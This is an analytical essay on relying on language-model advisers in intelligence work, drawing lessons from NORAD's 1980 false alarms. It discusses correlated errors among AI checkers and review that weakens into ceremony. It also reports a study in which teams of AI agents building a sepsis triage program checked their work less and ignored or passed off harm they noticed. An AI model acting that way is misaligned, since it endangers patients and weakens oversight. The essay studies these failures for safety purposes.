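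Adding more checkers also doesn't help much. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, and their average correlation was 0.391. A standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), shows that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but this comparison favours humans because the majority view of 100 annotators defined the right answer.

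Chen tested a larger group of 67 models on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a joint failure.

Disagreement between models is more useful than their agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. Counting votes discards this information, but an agency can use it by sending every disagreement to a specialist. Comparing answers doesn't reveal errors that the models share, and the models' confidence may not reveal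 them either. In a small test on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

AI agents that work in teams have another problem, which resembles Sagan's social shirking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either a single agent or a team of nine copies of the same model build a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. Two less capable models showed little difference between teams and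 single agents on the same task.

The agents in teams checked the finished program less often. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat and several kinds of mutual review, including reviews specifically for safety problems, but none reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, and to give every agent a written safety specification. This agrees with the evidence from nuclear organizations that a system needs one owner. However, building a program differs from assessing intelligence, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

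An agency could test the prediction on its own adviser by inserting known errors into real summaries and counting how many the checker flags. If the checker caught nearly as many as an independent one would, the prediction would be wrong for that material. The published measurements come mostly from exam questions and short claims, so results for intelligence reports could be better or worse. The prediction does not cover other kinds of checkers, such as a simple program that compares every date and number in a summary with the source document.

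### Human review will remain the rule and weaken in practice

On 3 June 1980, people were in control throughout and had sensor data showing that there was no attack. Podvig attributes their decision to go through the conferences anyway to their checklists. He asks readers to imagine that the screens had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might then not have resolved the question, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its assessment either.

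Organizations will probably keep the rule that an official approves an adviser's work, because it is popular and easy to keep on paper. But the rule does not set how much time the official gets. An analyst who approves 40 summaries in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If the adviser lets the office produce 160, the analyst still signs every summary but has only three minutes for each.

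Williams and Yampolskiy call this kind of change "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from the written procedure. It happened at Minot, where four groups should have checked the missiles. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* lists "ceremonial oversight" among the problems that pre-deployment tests cannot detect.

The clearest military evidence comes from Patriot air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Maas, drawing on Scharre, attributes the shootdowns partly to operators who were nominally in control but trusted the system and approved its mistaken requests out of habit. Kroll and colleagues add that people who only supervise automation tend to lose track of what is happening.

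So far, there is only evidence of pressure to use language models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has encouraged staff to load their papers into GenAI.mil and have it draft reports to Congress. When workers were unsure how to use AI, "we just blew through that", according to Hale's report for TechRadar. This does not show that the drafts go unread, and a late report to Congress matters much less than a missile warning.

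An agency can measure whether review is weakening by logging how long officials spend on each approval and how often they change something, and by inserting known errors. If officials catch as many of these errors after a year as in the first month, and as many under a deadline as without one, the prediction is wrong. SAC's rule of July 1980 is a reason to think the prediction could be wrong. The rule was also a checklist, but it specified which independent data the duty officer should check before sounding the klaxon.

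### Changes to the design will wait for contracts and owners

Repairs to the warning system came slowly when several commands had to agree on them. *Machine Failing* describes a repair that was finished but arrived too late. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists knew that the system's timing became inaccurate if the computer ran for too long, and they had written a patch, but they had not made it a priority because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for long without restarting it.

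Five organizations could easily share responsibility for one adviser. One company trains the model and another hosts it on a classified network. A programme office writes its standing instructions, a command supplies the documents, and a headquarters decides who must approve its work. The supplier can replace the model in a day. Changing what an officer sees on the screen, or requiring a second office to confirm an assessment, takes much longer because several of these organizations have to agree. Agencies will therefore update their models often and leave the screens and procedures around them unchanged.

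GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, and officials said their policies did not require it. In some cases, companies had introduced AI tools before the agency had specific requirements for them. An agency that never wrote down what it needed will struggle to show later that the design was wrong. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons.

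There is some evidence against this prediction. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force used software from its Kessel Run unit, which develops programs in short cycles, and *Machine Failing* credits this approach with reducing safety risks. The prediction would fail if agencies regularly changed the design within, say, six months of finding a fault that crossed the boundary between two owners.

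### Why learning could be easier this time

There is also a case that organizations will learn from an adviser's errors much faster than NORAD learned from its false alarms.

NORAD's review board spent four months on the November alarm and never reproduced the failure. With an adviser, investigators can repeat the event if the agency has kept the question, the documents the system retrieved, the standing instructions and the exact model version. If an error occurs in 1 run out of 100, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs. They can then remove one document or reword one instruction and run it again. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that fuller records would let investigators identify causes more precisely.

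Some tests do not require anyone to know the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The method misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

An adviser also gives its users far more experience to learn from than a nuclear warning system does. It would take about 3,000 years without an accidental nuclear war to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year. Specialists could grade 3,000 of an adviser's answers in a few weeks. If they found no serious errors, they could conclude with the same confidence that the adviser makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers in ordinary work, though not in a crisis.

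Updates are also quick, so a corrected model can reach every user overnight, but so can a new fault. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a security program in 2024 that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance.

Maas's exception is the strongest reason for hope, because people usually have more time to check advice than to check a missile alert. An analyst with a day to spare can open the original reports, ask a colleague or wait for more evidence, which nobody at SAC could do on 3 June 1980.

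All this makes it easier to learn from failures, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Someone still has to mark an answer as wrong before investigators can replay it. The hopeful prediction would be wrong if agencies kept complete logs for a year or two but rarely replayed failures, or if the same kind of error kept recurring after repairs.

### Limits of the comparison

The most important difference is that an adviser's judgement often has no independent sensor to check it. Operators can check a satellite's report of a missile launch against radar, and everyone knows within half an hour whether the missile was real. If a model concludes that a government is preparing for war, there may be no similar check. The government may not have decided, or it may change its plans because of how others react, so nobody ever learns whether the model was right. A replay then reproduces the answer without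 showing whether it was a mistake. A language model's mistakes also usually come in a plausible paragraph, while in June 1980 the screens showed senseless numbers that varied from post to post. Both differences make errors harder to catch than they were at NORAD. Other differences favour the adviser. Most of its tasks have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and an office can stop using it for a week, whereas NORAD could not stop watching for missiles. The historical evidence consists of a few well-documented alarms in one country in peacetime. It can suggest what to look for, but it is too limited to show how often the predictions will come true.

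### An exercise mistaken for mobilization

A hypothetical case shows how a narrow repair differs from a change of design. Suppose a regional headquarters uses a language model to write a morning summary from several hundred reports. A neighbouring state has begun its yearly military exercise. Reports received overnight describe three brigades moving by rail, a new field hospital near the border and cancelled leave. The model writes that the state is mobilizing and could attack within days. The state announced the exercise two weeks earlier, but the system did not retrieve the notice. An analyst remembers it and rewrites the paragraph before the commander arrives.

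She may never report the error, because it did no harm. If she does, the missing notice is the obvious explanation. Staff add an instruction telling the model to look for scheduled exercises before it assesses troop movements, and they have a second model check the summary. These changes take an afternoon and are worth making. When staff replay that night's reports, the model gets the answer right.

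However, the second model reads the same documents, so if the notice is missing again, its absence will probably mislead both models, even if they were trained differently. The new instruction to look for exercises also encourages the opposite mistake. A government can announce an exercise to disguise a mobilization, and a model following the instruction will find the announcement and may take the mobilization for an exercise.

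To change the design, the headquarters has to ask why one paragraph could turn scattered reports into a warning of war. In a new design, the model lists the movements with their sources and gives both explanations without choosing between them. It also lists observations that would tell them apart, such as whether ammunition has left the depots. A separate desk keeps its own calendar of exercises and does not use the model. One officer is responsible for the whole arrangement and can suspend the summaries.

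| Next event | Narrow repair | Change of design |
|---|---|---|
| An announced exercise, with the notice on file | Probably correct | Probably correct |
| An announced exercise, with the notice missing | Both models probably wrong | The exercise desk has the date |
| An exercise that nobody announced | Probably wrong | Both explanations stay open until better evidence arrives |
| A mobilization disguised as an exercise | Probably dismissed | Ammunition movements may expose it |

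Suppose the model, working alone, mistakes 1 exercise in 20 for a mobilization. With the lowest correlation in the earlier table, the model and its checker would both make this mistake on 1 exercise in 72. Replacing the checker with an exercise desk that is no more accurate but makes independent errors would reduce this to 1 in 400.

However, a headquarters that acts only when the model and the desk both report a mobilization will miss more real ones. If each would miss 1 in 20, the headquarters will miss about 1 in 10. It should therefore require agreement only for steps that are hard to reverse or that the other side might take as a threat. A report from either source should be enough to order more reconnaissance.

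The design change also takes longer, because the exercise desk may belong to another command and the new layout may require a contract change. Until the design changes, the headquarters has only the narrow repair. It can test that repair's limits by replaying old reports with the exercise notice missing, out of date or deliberately false.
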